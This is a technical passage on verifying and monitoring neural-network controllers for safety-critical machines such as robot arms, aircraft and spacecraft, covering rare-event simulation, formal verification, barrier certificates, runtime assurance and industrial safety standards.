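Suppose the arm hits the worker whenever the detector overstates the distance by more than 19 centimetres, and the detector's errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 4 centimetres. The limit is 4.75 standard deviations from the mean, so the true probability of a collision is about one in a million. If the simulation instead draws errors centred on 19 centimetres, half of the runs fail. Errors of 19 centimetres are then about 79,000 times as common as under the true distribution.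 To correct for this, a run with exactly that error counts as 1/79,000 of a failure. About 540 runs are then enough to estimate the probability with a relative error of 10%. Drawing from the true distribution would take more than 180,000 times as many.

The example is an easy case because the cause of the collision was known in advance. If glare causes most collisions and the altered simulation rarely includes glare, the estimate will usually be far too low, and the results may look consistent enough that nobody notices. Long runs are also difficult because each run's weight is the product of the ratios for all its steps, so a few runs with very large weights can dominate the estimate.

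Multilevel splitting avoids the weights by dividing a rare event into more common stages. Suppose one reach in ten brings the arm's margin below 50 centimetres. The program saves those runs at the moment they cross that level, makes several copies of each, and continues the copies with fresh random disturbances. It then counts how many get below 40 centimetres, copies those, and so on down to zero:

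$$P(\rho < 0) = P(\rho < 0.5) \times P(\rho < 0.4 \mid \rho < 0.5) \times \cdots \times P(\rho < 0 \mid \rho < 0.1)$$

If each of the six factors is a tenth, the product is one in a million. Estimating it with an error of 10% takes about 5,400 runs at each level, or 32,400 in all, if the copies behave independently. That is about 3,000 times fewer than plain simulation needs, and the method doesn't require knowing beforehand which errors cause collisions. It works best when runs approach failure gradually, and helps much less if the detector suddenly stops detecting a hand while the margin still looks large.

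All these estimates depend on the scenario model, the probabilities that engineers assign to the disturbances. If the detector's errors have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres instead of 4, the true failure probability is about one in 14,000, which is 71 times the estimate. Running more simulations with the same model would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it. For the trading program, the chance of runaway selling depends on how the simulated traders respond to a falling price, which is much harder to measure than a camera's error.

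### Proving a property of the network

A proof covers every input in a region, including those that no test would try. A neural-network verifier takes a condition $P$ on the input and a condition $Q$ on the output of a network $N$. It then looks for an input $x$ that satisfies

$$P(x) \wedge \neg Q(N(x))$$

Such an input is a counterexample. If the verifier can show that none exists, the property holds throughout the region.

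Each ReLU neuron is either on, and passes its input through unchanged, or off, and outputs zero. Once a verifier assumes which neurons are on, the rest is linear arithmetic, which computers handle well. As with MC/DC, the number of on-off combinations makes this difficult. The verification problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

A tiny network shows how verifiers avoid trying every combination of on and off neurons. Let the input $x$ lie between 0 and 1, let the two neurons compute $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ and $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(1 - 2x)$, and let the output be $h_1 + h_2$. The verifier must prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so bounding them separately gives an upper bound of 2, which is too loose. The verifier then splits the problem on whether the first neuron is on. If it is off, $x$ is at most 0.5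 and the output is $h_2$, which is at most 1. If it is on, $x$ is above 0.5, so the second neuron is off and the output is $h_1$, which is also at most 1. The property therefore holds in both cases. This method of bounding first and splitting only where the bounds are too loose is called branch and bound, and the best current tools use it.

Reluplex, which Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published in 2017, made such proofs practical for small networks. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It sets the ReLU conditions aside at first, repairs those that the current solution violates, and splits the problem into cases only when repairs keep failing. Its successor is Marabou.

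The researchers tried Reluplex on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The 45 networks each have 300 neurons, five inputs describing the two aircraft, and five outputs that score the possible turning advice. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. One property is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Unlike the correction tables of Christensen and colleagues, a proof of this property also covers the points between the grid points.

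The original checks took between seconds and days each, and some never finished. Four of the ten properties apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 queries. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that three tools have now settled all of them within a limit of 116 seconds per query, proving the property in 139 cases and finding counterexamples in the other 47.

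Other networks in the competition have up to 138 million parameters, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. Despite the size of the networks, the proofs for image networks are usually narrow, because the queries cover tiny regions. In a benchmark on object recognition for indoor robots, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof that this leaves the answer unchanged is much weaker than a proof that a detector always finds a hand. Some queries about small regions are also too hard to settle. The organisers selected 60 queries about six image classifiers, deliberately including difficult ones, and α,β-CROWN settled 38.

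For the person detector, the main obstacle is writing the input condition, because nobody has a formula for all images that contain a hand. The condition is much easier to write for a controller whose inputs are a few distances and speeds. The open problems listed in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) include scale and the limited range of properties that engineers can express.

Verifiers can have bugs too. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from the tool in fourth place and one from the winner. They list none for second-placed Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Anyone can rerun a counterexample, but a verdict that none exists depends on the verifier being right. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round. The organisers eventually want to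 require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### Following the whole loop

A proof about a network alone covers one decision. To cover a run, reachability analysis starts with a set of possible states, calculates every action the network could choose in those states and every state the machine could reach next, and repeats this for each step. If none of these states is unsafe, no run from the starting set fails within the period analysed.

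The exact sets quickly become too complicated to store, so tools enclose them in simpler shapes that are slightly too large, and the excess can build up. Suppose a controller halves an error at each step by applying a correction of $-0.5x$. An error between −1 and 1 then shrinks to between −0.5 and 0.5. A tool that bounds the error and the correction separately loses the link between them, so it adds a range of ±1 to a range of ±0.5 and gets ±1.5. After ten steps its bound is about ±58, while the true error is at most 0.001. Good tools therefore track how the action depends on the state.

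Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, apply four tools to 12 control problems with between two and twelve state variables. These are some of the results for CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich:

| System | State variables | Controller's layers | Period covered | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 6 | 5 of 20 neurons | 5 s | Proved | 3 s |
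| Quadrotor reaching and holding a height | 12 | 3 of 64 | 5 s | Proved | 33 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 6 s | Proved | 412 s |
| Same robot, trained for robustness | 4 | 2 of 64 | 6 s | Proved | 2 s |
| Spacecraft obeying a speed limit | 4 | 2 of 256 | 40 s | Undecided | 95 s |

The number of state variables is a poor predictor of how hard a system is to verify, since the quadrotor has three times as many as the spacecraft. Robust training made the second robot controller about 180 times faster to verify than the first, though the networks are the same size. We can infer little about the spacecraft's safety from the undecided result. Its simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's enclosing sets grew too large to be useful.

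*Closing the Loop* (2026) found that on several of these problems, most of the excess came from approximating the plant (the machine or vehicle under control) rather than the network. In one problem with a 500-neuron controller, the first pass left only seven neurons that could be either on or off, so a better network verifier would not help much there.

The starting set and the plant model also limit what a proof covers. CORA proved that a controller can balance a pole on a cart, but only after Sasaki and colleagues cut the starting range of each of the four variables to 40% of its original width, so the proof covers less than 3% of the original volume of starting states. CORA also checked networks that tell a pilot to climb or descend to avoid a second aircraft. For an aircraft descending at 22.5 feet a second, it proved that the two stay apart for ten seconds if the pilot always accelerates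 by the middle amount the advice allows. It found a violation with the same networks if the pilot always makes the worst permitted choice.

### Barrier certificates

An arm that works all day needs a proof that covers more than a few seconds. A barrier certificate is a function $B$ that separates the states a run can reach from the unsafe ones. Let $X_I$ be the set of starting states, $X_U$ the unsafe states, $\pi$ the controller and $f$ the plant. The certificate must satisfy

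$$
\begin{aligned}
B(x) &\le 0 && \text{for every } x \in X_I \\
B(x) &> 0 && \text{for every } x \in X_U \\
B(f(x, \pi(x))) &\le 0 && \text{whenever } B(x) \le 0
\end{aligned}
$$

Every run starts where $B$ is zero or less, and no step can take it to where $B$ is positive, so it never reaches an unsafe state. For the controller that halves its error, suppose the error starts between −1 and 1 and is unsafe at 2 or more in magnitude. The function $B(x) = x^2 - 1$ meets all three conditions, because an error of at most 1 in magnitude becomes an error of at most 0.5. This argument covers runs of any length without tracking the set of states step by step.

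Finding $B$ is the hard part. Developers can train a second neural network to serve as the certificate, then use a verifier to check the conditions. A function that passes the check is valid no matter how it was produced. The check is necessary because trained certificates can fail it. VNN-COMP 2026 included 12 queries about learned certificates for systems with two to six state variables, and the best tools proved six and refuted six.

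Mandal and colleagues used this approach for a 12-kilogram spacecraft that must dock with another without exceeding a speed limit, which is about 0.2 metres a second near the target. The state has two position and two velocity coordinates. In simulation alone, compliance with the limit varied erratically with network size. They ran each network 4,000 times, and all the networks had two layers. The one with 32 neurons per layer obeyed the limit in only 5% of its runs, the one with 64 in all of its runs, and the one with 200 in 92%.

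Their certificate $V$ covers reaching the goal as well as avoiding danger. For constants $\alpha > \beta$ and $\epsilon > 0$, it must be at most $\beta$ on the starting states and at least $\alpha$ on the unsafe states. From any state outside the goal where $V(x) \le \beta$, each step must also lower it:

$$V(x) - V(f(x, \pi(x))) \ge \epsilon$$

$V$ cannot decrease forever, so the craft must eventually reach the goal. $V$ also never rises above $\beta$ on the way, so the craft never enters an unsafe state.

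The researchers used a small controller, with two layers of 20 neurons, and a certificate with two layers of 30. They trained both together and used Marabou to search for counterexamples. They added points near each counterexample to the training data and repeated the process until Marabou found no more. With a limit of 12 hours, the basic method succeeded in only one of 25 attempts. Fixing the certificate's values in the goal and unsafe regions in advance made it work for starting positions up to three metres from the target in each direction. To cover more distant starting positions, they trained a chain of controllers, each of which brings the craft to where the next can take over. A chain of five covered starting positions up to 11 metres away in each direction and took about 5.7 hours, counting the fastest of five attempts at the last stage and the quickest route through the earlier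 ones.

This proves both safety and arrival for a learned controller, but in practice it sets no useful deadline. $V$ is guaranteed to fall by only one ten-millionth per step, so a fall of one unit could take ten million steps, although simulated craft typically docked in 50 to 60. The proof also assumes that the controller receives the exact position and velocity, uses simplified equations for orbital motion, and checks the speed limit only at each time step. The spacecraft problem that CORA could not solve has the same equations and speed limit, but its controller was much larger and the craft started 70 to 106 metres away along each axis. Mandal and colleagues could also retrain their controller until they could prove it safe, whereas CORA had to analyse a finished one.

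Engineers know the equations for a spacecraft well. They have none for a worker, but they can assume a limit, such as a hand speed of two metres a second, and prove that the arm is safe for every movement within that limit. The proof does not cover a worker who stumbles into the zone faster than that. Nobody has equations, or even trustworthy limits, for how a market responds to a sale or how a patient's body responds to an infection. Search and sampling are therefore the realistic ways to check whole runs of the trading program and the sepsis alarm, although a proof can still cover a simple rule inside the software, such as a cap on order size.

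### Certificates from sampled runs

When the equations are unknown, engineers can fit a certificate to recorded runs. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, train a network $V$ on runs from randomly chosen starting states. For safety over $T$ steps, $V$ must again be at most zero on the starting states and positive on the unsafe ones. Let $a$ be its highest value on the starting states and $b$ its lowest value on the unsafe ones. Each step of a run, from $x_k$ to $x_{k+1}$, must then satisfy

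$$V(x_{k+1}) < V(x_k) + \frac{b - a}{T}$$

$V$ may therefore rise a little at each step, but not by enough to reach the value of an unsafe state within $T$ steps.

Training can check this last condition only on the runs it has, so Rickard and colleagues limit the probability that a new run would break it. Their argument rests on compression. If a few of the runs would have been enough to produce the same certificate, the others serve as a test that it has passed. In the simplest bound of this kind, $k$ of $N$ runs determine the certificate, with $k$ fixed in advance. With confidence $1 - \delta$, the probability of a violation is at most the $\epsilon$ that solves

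$$\binom{N}{k} (1 - \epsilon)^{N-k} = \delta$$

For 1,000 runs, five of which determine the certificate, the limit at 95% confidence is about 3.2%. If $k$ is zero, the formula becomes the $3/N$ rule. Rickard and colleagues use a more refined bound that lets them find $k$ during training. Their bounds also scale well to many state variables, whereas an earlier method's guarantees worsen exponentially with the dimension of the space it samples.

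Despite its name, the certificate provides only a probability. An assessor who only wants an upper limit on the chance of failure would do better to count failures, since 1,000 runs without one support a limit of 0.3%. The certificate may still be useful because engineers might use it to design a better controller, which Rickard and colleagues see as a next step. Both limits assume that future runs start from the same mix of states as the recorded runs and that the system still behaves as it did in those runs.

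## Checking and overriding the system while it runs

Proofs and failure estimates depend on assumptions that may no longer hold once a machine is in use. Runtime assurance adds a simpler, verified mechanism that monitors the running controller and overrides it before the system crosses a safety limit.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the rescue of a student F-16 pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The pilot fainted in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The controller here was a person, but the design also suits a neural network because it does not depend on how the controller works.

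### Switching to a backup

At each step, the learned controller proposes an action, and a monitor uses a model of the machine to calculate the state that the action would produce. If the machine could still recover from that state, a switch lets the action through. Otherwise the switch sends the command of a verified backup controller, such as full braking:

$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{learned}} & \text{if } F(x, u_{\text{learned}}) \in S \\ u_{\text{backup}}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

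Here $x$ is the current state, $F$ is the model, and $S$ is the safe set, meaning the states from which the backup can keep the machine within its limits indefinitely. A state can be within those limits and still lie outside $S$. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car traveling at 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall has not hit anything, but it can't stop in time.

A machine that starts in $S$ stays there, because the switch accepts a learned action only if it leads to a state in $S$, and the backup always keeps the machine in $S$. The argument resembles that of an offline barrier certificate but requires no facts about the learned controller. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed this arrangement in the 1990s and called it the Simplex architecture.

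Engineers can work out $S$ in advance for simple machines. For complicated ones, the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre from the proposed next state, then checks that the manoeuvre breaks no limit and ends in a known safe state, such as at rest, as Auto GCAS does. The further ahead the simulation runs, the more sensitive it is to noise and errors in the model.

Designers must also decide when to return control to the learned controller. If it regains control as soon as the danger passes, the machine may switch rapidly between the two controllers, which wears out motors and alarms people. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

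### Where the arm must brake

Suppose the robot arm moves towards a worker at $v = 1.5$ metres a second and brakes at $a = 5$ metres per second squared, so that it stops in 0.3 seconds. The worker's hand approaches at $w = 2$ metres a second. The reaction time $\tau$ covers the wait for the next camera image, the detector's and monitor's calculations, and the delay before the brakes take hold. Before the arm stops, the gap between them shrinks by

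$$D = w\left(\tau + \frac{v}{a}\right) + v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The three terms are the hand's movement, the arm's movement before it brakes, and the arm's braking distance. If $\tau$ is 0.3 seconds, they are 1.2, 0.45 and 0.225 metres, so the monitor must act when the hand is 1.875 metres away. To keep half a metre between the hand and the arm, it must act at 2.375 metres. The 1.2-metre zone in the earlier example allowed only for the hand's movement and is too small for an arm moving this fast.

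Reaction time accounts for 1.05 of the 1.875 metres. Cutting it to 0.1 seconds would reduce $D$ to 1.175 metres, just inside the old zone. The engineers could instead keep the slower reaction and limit the arm to about 0.77 metres a second. A textbook version of the problem, such as the one Hobbs and colleagues use for a vehicle approaching a wall, includes only the last term.

### Filters that intervene gradually

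A Simplex switch leaves the learned controller alone until the last moment and then takes over completely. A control barrier function allows a smoother response. It is a function $h(x)$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. If the machine moves according to $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, the filter chooses the action closest to the learned one that satisfies an inequality:

$$\min_u \|u - u_{\text{learned}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x) \cdot \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

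The left side of the inequality is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. $h$ can therefore fall quickly when the machine is deep inside the safe set but cannot fall at all when it is at the edge, so the machine cannot leave the set.

A suitable function for an arm approaching a fixed post at distance $d$, ignoring reaction time, is $h = 2ad - v^2$. With $\alpha(h) = 2h$, the inequality limits the arm's acceleration towards the post to at most $h/v - a$. An arm moving at 1.5 metres a second may hold its speed when the post is a metre away. It must brake at about 3.2 metres per second squared at half a metre, and at the full 5 metres per second squared at 22.5 centimetres.

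The filter works only if every safe state has an available action that satisfies the inequality. Full braking always satisfies it here, but finding a suitable $h$ for a complicated machine is as hard as finding one for an offline proof.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tried a related filter on a modified F-16. It blends the pilot's command with a backup turn:

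$$u = (1 - \lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

Here $h$ is the smallest margin along the simulated backup turn, and $\beta$ sets how late the filter steps in. The team completed 14 tests over five flights in September 2024, in which the pilot deliberately flew at the limits. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and out of the forbidden airspace. It exceeded its acceleration limit of 4 g by fractions of a g, because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than those in the model. The aircraft also bobbed up and down while the pilot pushed against an altitude limit.

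The flights show that such a filter can run on a real fighter, but they are weak evidence about rare failures. Even if all 14 tests count as successes, they rule out only failure rates above about 19%, at 95% confidence. The pilot was also human, not a network. Singletary heads a company that develops this kind of safety technology.

In reinforcement learning, shielding means blocking a controller's unsafe actions during training. With a sound shield, a real robot arm could practise near people. The usual alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each unsafe action, but engineers find the penalty hard to set, and it doesn't guarantee safe behaviour in later use. According to Hobbs and colleagues, how best to include a shield in training is still an open question. A controller that never experiences the results of unsafe actions may keep proposing them and so always need the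 shield.

### The aviation standard

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually known by its number, F3269, turns this design into a set of requirements. The standards body ASTM International first published it in 2017, with uncrewed aircraft in mind. The learned component is a "complex function", the standard's term for anything that developers did not build to accepted aviation practices. Around it stand four kinds of component:

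- an input manager, which checks sensor data for errors and inconsistencies
- a safety monitor
- a switch
- one or more recovery functions, which are the backups.

These four must meet whatever level of assurance the hazard analysis requires. Designers must account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, including the $\tau$ in the robot example. They should also set an acceptable false-alarm rate.

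The standard defines coverage as the overlap of two sets of conditions, those in which the monitor can detect trouble and those in which a recovery function can deal with it:

$$D_{\text{RTA}} = D_{\text{recovery}} \cap D_{\text{monitor}}$$

If the arm's monitor works only in indoor lighting and its brakes are verified only for loads up to five kilograms, the arm is covered only when both conditions hold. Designers must ensure that nobody relies on the protection when either condition fails.

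ASTM also intends the practice to let developers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. This would help a team that retrains its controller every month, because the evidence for the monitor and backup remains valid as long as the machine and its surroundings don't change.

### Does the learned controller still matter?

By this reasoning, safety does not depend on the quality of the learned controller if four premises hold, each of which can fail: the engineers know which states are unsafe, the sensors report the state correctly, the backup works from every point at which the switch might activate it, and there is a safe state for the backup to reach. Under these premises, a terrible controller would trigger the backup so often that it finished no parts, but it would not hurt anyone.

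A robot arm's monitor might enforce a minimum distance between the arm and the worker. If the gripper releases a heavy part in mid-swing, the part can hit the worker while the arm stays two metres away. The monitor has worked as specified, but its designers did not list a flying part as an unsafe state.

Faulty sensing can make the backup itself dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a failed navigation sensor could cause Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so the system checks its inputs and will not act when a supporting subsystem has failed. Camera faults can be less obvious. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann simulated dirt on the lens of a camera used to steer an aircraft along a runway. One network was better overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of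 the image. A second was less accurate but less sensitive to dirt, so their monitor switches to it when dirt appears in those places. Switching helps only if the monitor can detect the dirt. Similarly, if the arm's monitor uses the same person detector as its controller, both will miss a grey glove on a grey bench.

A backup verified under one set of conditions may not work in another. If a heavier load cuts the arm's braking from 5 to 3 metres per second squared, the distance it needs rises from 1.175 to 1.725 metres, even with the faster reaction time. Two limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft about to hit the ground and enter forbidden airspace at the same time. A system that deals with the most critical danger first will pull up, and may then enter the forbidden airspace.

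Some systems have no safe state to fall back on. A robot arm can stop and an aeroplane can circle, but a sepsis alarm has no equivalent. If its monitor flags a score as unreliable, suppressing the alert may delay treatment, and sending it may lead to needless antibiotics. COMPOSER withholds such scores, which is safe only if someone examines the patient anyway.

Halting a trading program can also leave unsold shares exposed to a fall in price. If a monitor stops a program after it has sold 1.2 million of a client's two million shares, the remaining 800,000 are worth $40 million at $50 each. A 5% fall before selling resumes would cost the client $2 million. Kill switches, which cut off a program's orders, can prevent further bad trades but don't reduce the risk from shares it still holds.

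Hobbs and colleagues advocate runtime assurance but think the controller's quality still matters. They intend runtime assurance to "increase safety confidence", not to replace confidence in the main controller, and ASTM tells designers not to use it to make up for poor design. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the monitor and backup fail once in every 1,000 times the arm needs them. With the same monitor and backup, a learned controller that creates a dangerous situation once in 10,000 hours leads to an accident about once in ten million hours, while one that creates a dangerous situation every hour leads to an accident about every 1,000 hours.

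Even that assumes the monitor is no more likely to fail in situations that confuse the controller than in others. The argument for irrelevance therefore holds only for a perfect monitor, and no real monitor is perfect. Runtime assurance can still greatly reduce what engineers have to prove about the network, because they can test for a rate of one dangerous situation in 10,000 hours but not for one accident in ten million hours. Hobbs and colleagues would leave out runtime assurance when a simple controller can do the job or engineers can fully verify the main one, since it adds cost and more parts that can fail.

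### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also check a network's inputs. An out-of-distribution detector scores how much each input differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. ODIN, which Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and R. Srikant published in 2018, is a well-known detector for images. In one test, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, ODIN wrongly accepted 4.3% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 34.7% for an earlier method.

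Those figures are less useful on a factory floor than they sound. At ten images a second, a 5% false-alarm rate means a false alarm every two seconds on average. If one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, only about one alarm in 520 is genuine. Engineers could require three suspicious images in a row, but waiting for two more images takes 0.2 seconds, during which the arm and the hand move another 0.7 metres closer together.

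False alarms can remove all of a system's benefit. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up by Auto GCAS would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from the results that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

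Detecting unfamiliar inputs also does not reliably identify wrong outputs, because a network may handle a new kind of glove well and miss a hand in an image that looks ordinary. The network's own uncertainty estimates cannot replace a detector. *GURU* (2026) notes that these estimates get worse under distribution shift, when an independent check is most needed.

### Predicting a violation before it happens

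A predictive monitor forecasts the system's behavior over the next second or so and acts if the forecast crosses a limit. The monitor needs a margin for forecast error, which conformal prediction, a calibration method, calculates from recorded runs.

Suppose the team records $K$ reaches that it did not use to train the predictor. For reach $i$, let $R_i$ be the largest error at any moment between the forecast position of the hand and its true position. The team sorts these errors and takes as its margin $C$ the one in place

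$$k = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

counting from the smallest. For a new reach, the guarantee is

$$P(R_{\text{new}} \le C) \ge 1 - \delta$$

With 199 recorded reaches and $\delta$ at 5%, $C$ is the 190th smallest error. If $C$ is 12 centimetres, the monitor can enforce a half-metre limit by stopping the arm whenever the forecast distance falls below 62 centimetres. Because each $R_i$ is the worst error in a whole reach, the 95% probability applies to the entire trajectory. With a separate 95% margin for each moment, the error would exceed the margin at some point in a run far more often.

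The proof assumes nothing about how the predictor works. It requires only that the recorded reaches and the new one be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order. The new reach's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 200, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 190 smallest.

The guarantee is an average over all reaches, so the margin could fail for every worker in shiny gloves if such workers are rare. Guaranteeing a very low failure rate also takes a lot of data, as it does in failure-free testing. The formula gives a usable margin only if $K + 1$ is at least $1/\delta$, so a guarantee that allows one failure in ten million reaches needs about ten million recordings.

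Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. In the earlier example, a change of supplier raised the share of work in shiny gloves from 0.1% to 5%. If the margin fails on every reach in such gloves and on 4.9% of the others, its overall failure rate rises from 5% to 9.7%. The operator gets no warning from the calculation that the margin now holds on about 90% of reaches instead of the promised 95%. Developers can widen the margin to allow for a shift, but only if someone specifies how large the shift will be.

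The monitor can also cause a shift if workers reach differently once the arm stops for them. Recording new reaches with the monitor running would help until workers adapt again or the team retrains the controller.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of calibration to requirements that are hard to state as distances or speeds. An engineer supplies reference pictures, for instance of a gripper that is not holding an object. A trained network converts these and each new camera image into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and the monitor measures how far apart they are. In one example, the threshold is 0.409 and successive images score 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The last one breaks the rule "never grasp the object", and the gripper has indeed grasped it. Engineers don't have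 to build a separate detector for every concept, but the monitor, whose verification was the reason for trusting the design, now contains a learned component.

### Trusting the monitor

Simple monitors can contain bugs too. NASA engineers write some of theirs in Copilot, a language whose compiler turns a short specification into C code for the vehicle. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, built a tool that tries to prove that each monitor's C code always gives the same output as its specification. It uncovered several bugs in Copilot, including unsafe use of memory and a sign function that returned 1 for zero when the specification said 0. Copilot's developers have fixed them all. The tool took just under a year to build, so this level of checking is practical for small monitors.

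Zheng and colleagues propose basing the decision to override on all the evidence gathered before deployment, rather than on one anomaly score. Their monitor would check properties that engineers have already verified and take into account how close the system is to conditions in which it failed during testing. This should make an override easier to justify, but any gap in the earlier testing would also be a gap in the monitor.

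Scott and colleagues' tool checks that the compiled monitor matches its Copilot specification, but not that the specification is correct. If an engineer writes a mistranslated exception of the kind Newcomb and Ochoa found into the specification, the monitor will contain the same mistake and still pass verification.

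## Factory machines and safety integrity levels

Industrial safety standards limit how often a safety function may fail. The two main ones are IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety functions in general, and ISO 13849, which covers the safety-related parts of machine controls. Both were written for conventional hardware and software, and this has influenced where manufacturers put learned components.

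### How the standards grade a safety function

A grade applies to a whole safety function. The robot arm's "stop when a person comes too near" function depends on the scanner, the logic unit and the brakes, so dangerous failures in any of the three count toward the grade. For a function that acts no more than once a year, such as a chemical plant's emergency shutdown, IEC 61508 limits the chance that it fails when needed. For functions that act more often, it limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour. ISO 13849 uses only the hourly measure and calls its grades performance levels.

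| Safety integrity level (IEC 61508) | Chance of failure when needed (rare use) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent use) | Performance level (ISO 13849) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | a |
| 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | b and c |
| 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | d |
| 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | e |
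| 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | None |

ISO 13849 bases the required performance level on whether the injury could be permanent, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid it. For example, a worker who reaches into a robot arm's zone 100 times a day could lose a hand. The safety function needs level d if the worker could usually pull back in time, and level e if not.

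The person detector's 2,000 reaches without a dangerous error are far too few to demonstrate either level. They supported an upper limit of one dangerous error in 670 reaches, or about 0.019 an hour at 100 reaches per eight-hour day. Level d allows at most one dangerous error in a million hours, so the limit is nearly 20,000 times too high.

To show that a conventional function meets its target, engineers usually calculate how often its hardware will fail from the known failure rates of its parts, rather than relying on testing alone. Software does not wear out, so IEC 61508 prescribes development methods that become stricter at higher safety integrity levels. Neither approach covers a neural network's mistakes, because worn-out parts do not cause them and the standard lists no proven training methods. The standard's only entry on AI recommends against using it for fault correction at level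 2 or above.

### The 2025 robot standard

The ISO 10218 standard applies these grades to industrial robots. Its 2011 edition generally required performance level d, with enough redundancy that no single fault disables a safety function. The February 2025 edition is more detailed. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, it divides robots into Class I and Class II to set their functional safety requirements, and specifies how to measure the maximum force of a Class I arm. It also covers cybersecurity where an attack could affect safety.

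Part 1 covers the robot, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the installation around it, from integration to decommissioning. ANSI reports that Part 1 grew from 50 to 95 pages and Part 2 from 72 to 223, so most of the new text is for the firms that install robots.

The new edition also includes the rules for robots that share a space with people, which were previously in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066, according to The Robot Report. That document's formula for a safe distance includes the three terms of the arm's braking calculation and adds allowances for how far a hand can reach past the sensor before the sensor responds, and for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If the measured position of the hand can be off by 15 centimetres, the 1.875 metres calculated earlier becomes 2.025 metres, before any allowance for reaching past the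 sensor. The formula can account for a learned detector that measures distance slightly wrong, but no allowance is large enough to cover one that misses the hand altogether.

### Three uses of AI

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is India's identical edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report. It notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. It distinguishes AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. It also offers a finer scale of usage levels, shown here with examples for the robot arm:

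| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | A learned detector triggers the stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no decisions | A network diagnoses a failing sensor |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes the stopping logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions | An AI tool suggests test scenarios |
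| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A learned motion controller makes the scanner stop the arm more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | The same controller, behind a scanner and brakes designed for anything it might do |

TR 5469 also sorts the technology into three classes. Existing standards are enough to develop and review Class I. Class II needs additional methods, and no known methods reduce the risk of Class III enough. One product can span several classes. The ordinary code libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained model is more likely Class II or III.

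At levels A1 to C, TR 5469 gives no way to use Class III technology, and any learning must take place during development. At level D, engineers can apply existing standards to AI of any class, and the AI may keep learning in service. A machine can therefore contain a network that nobody knows how to verify, provided that the safety function is conventional and properly separated from the network.

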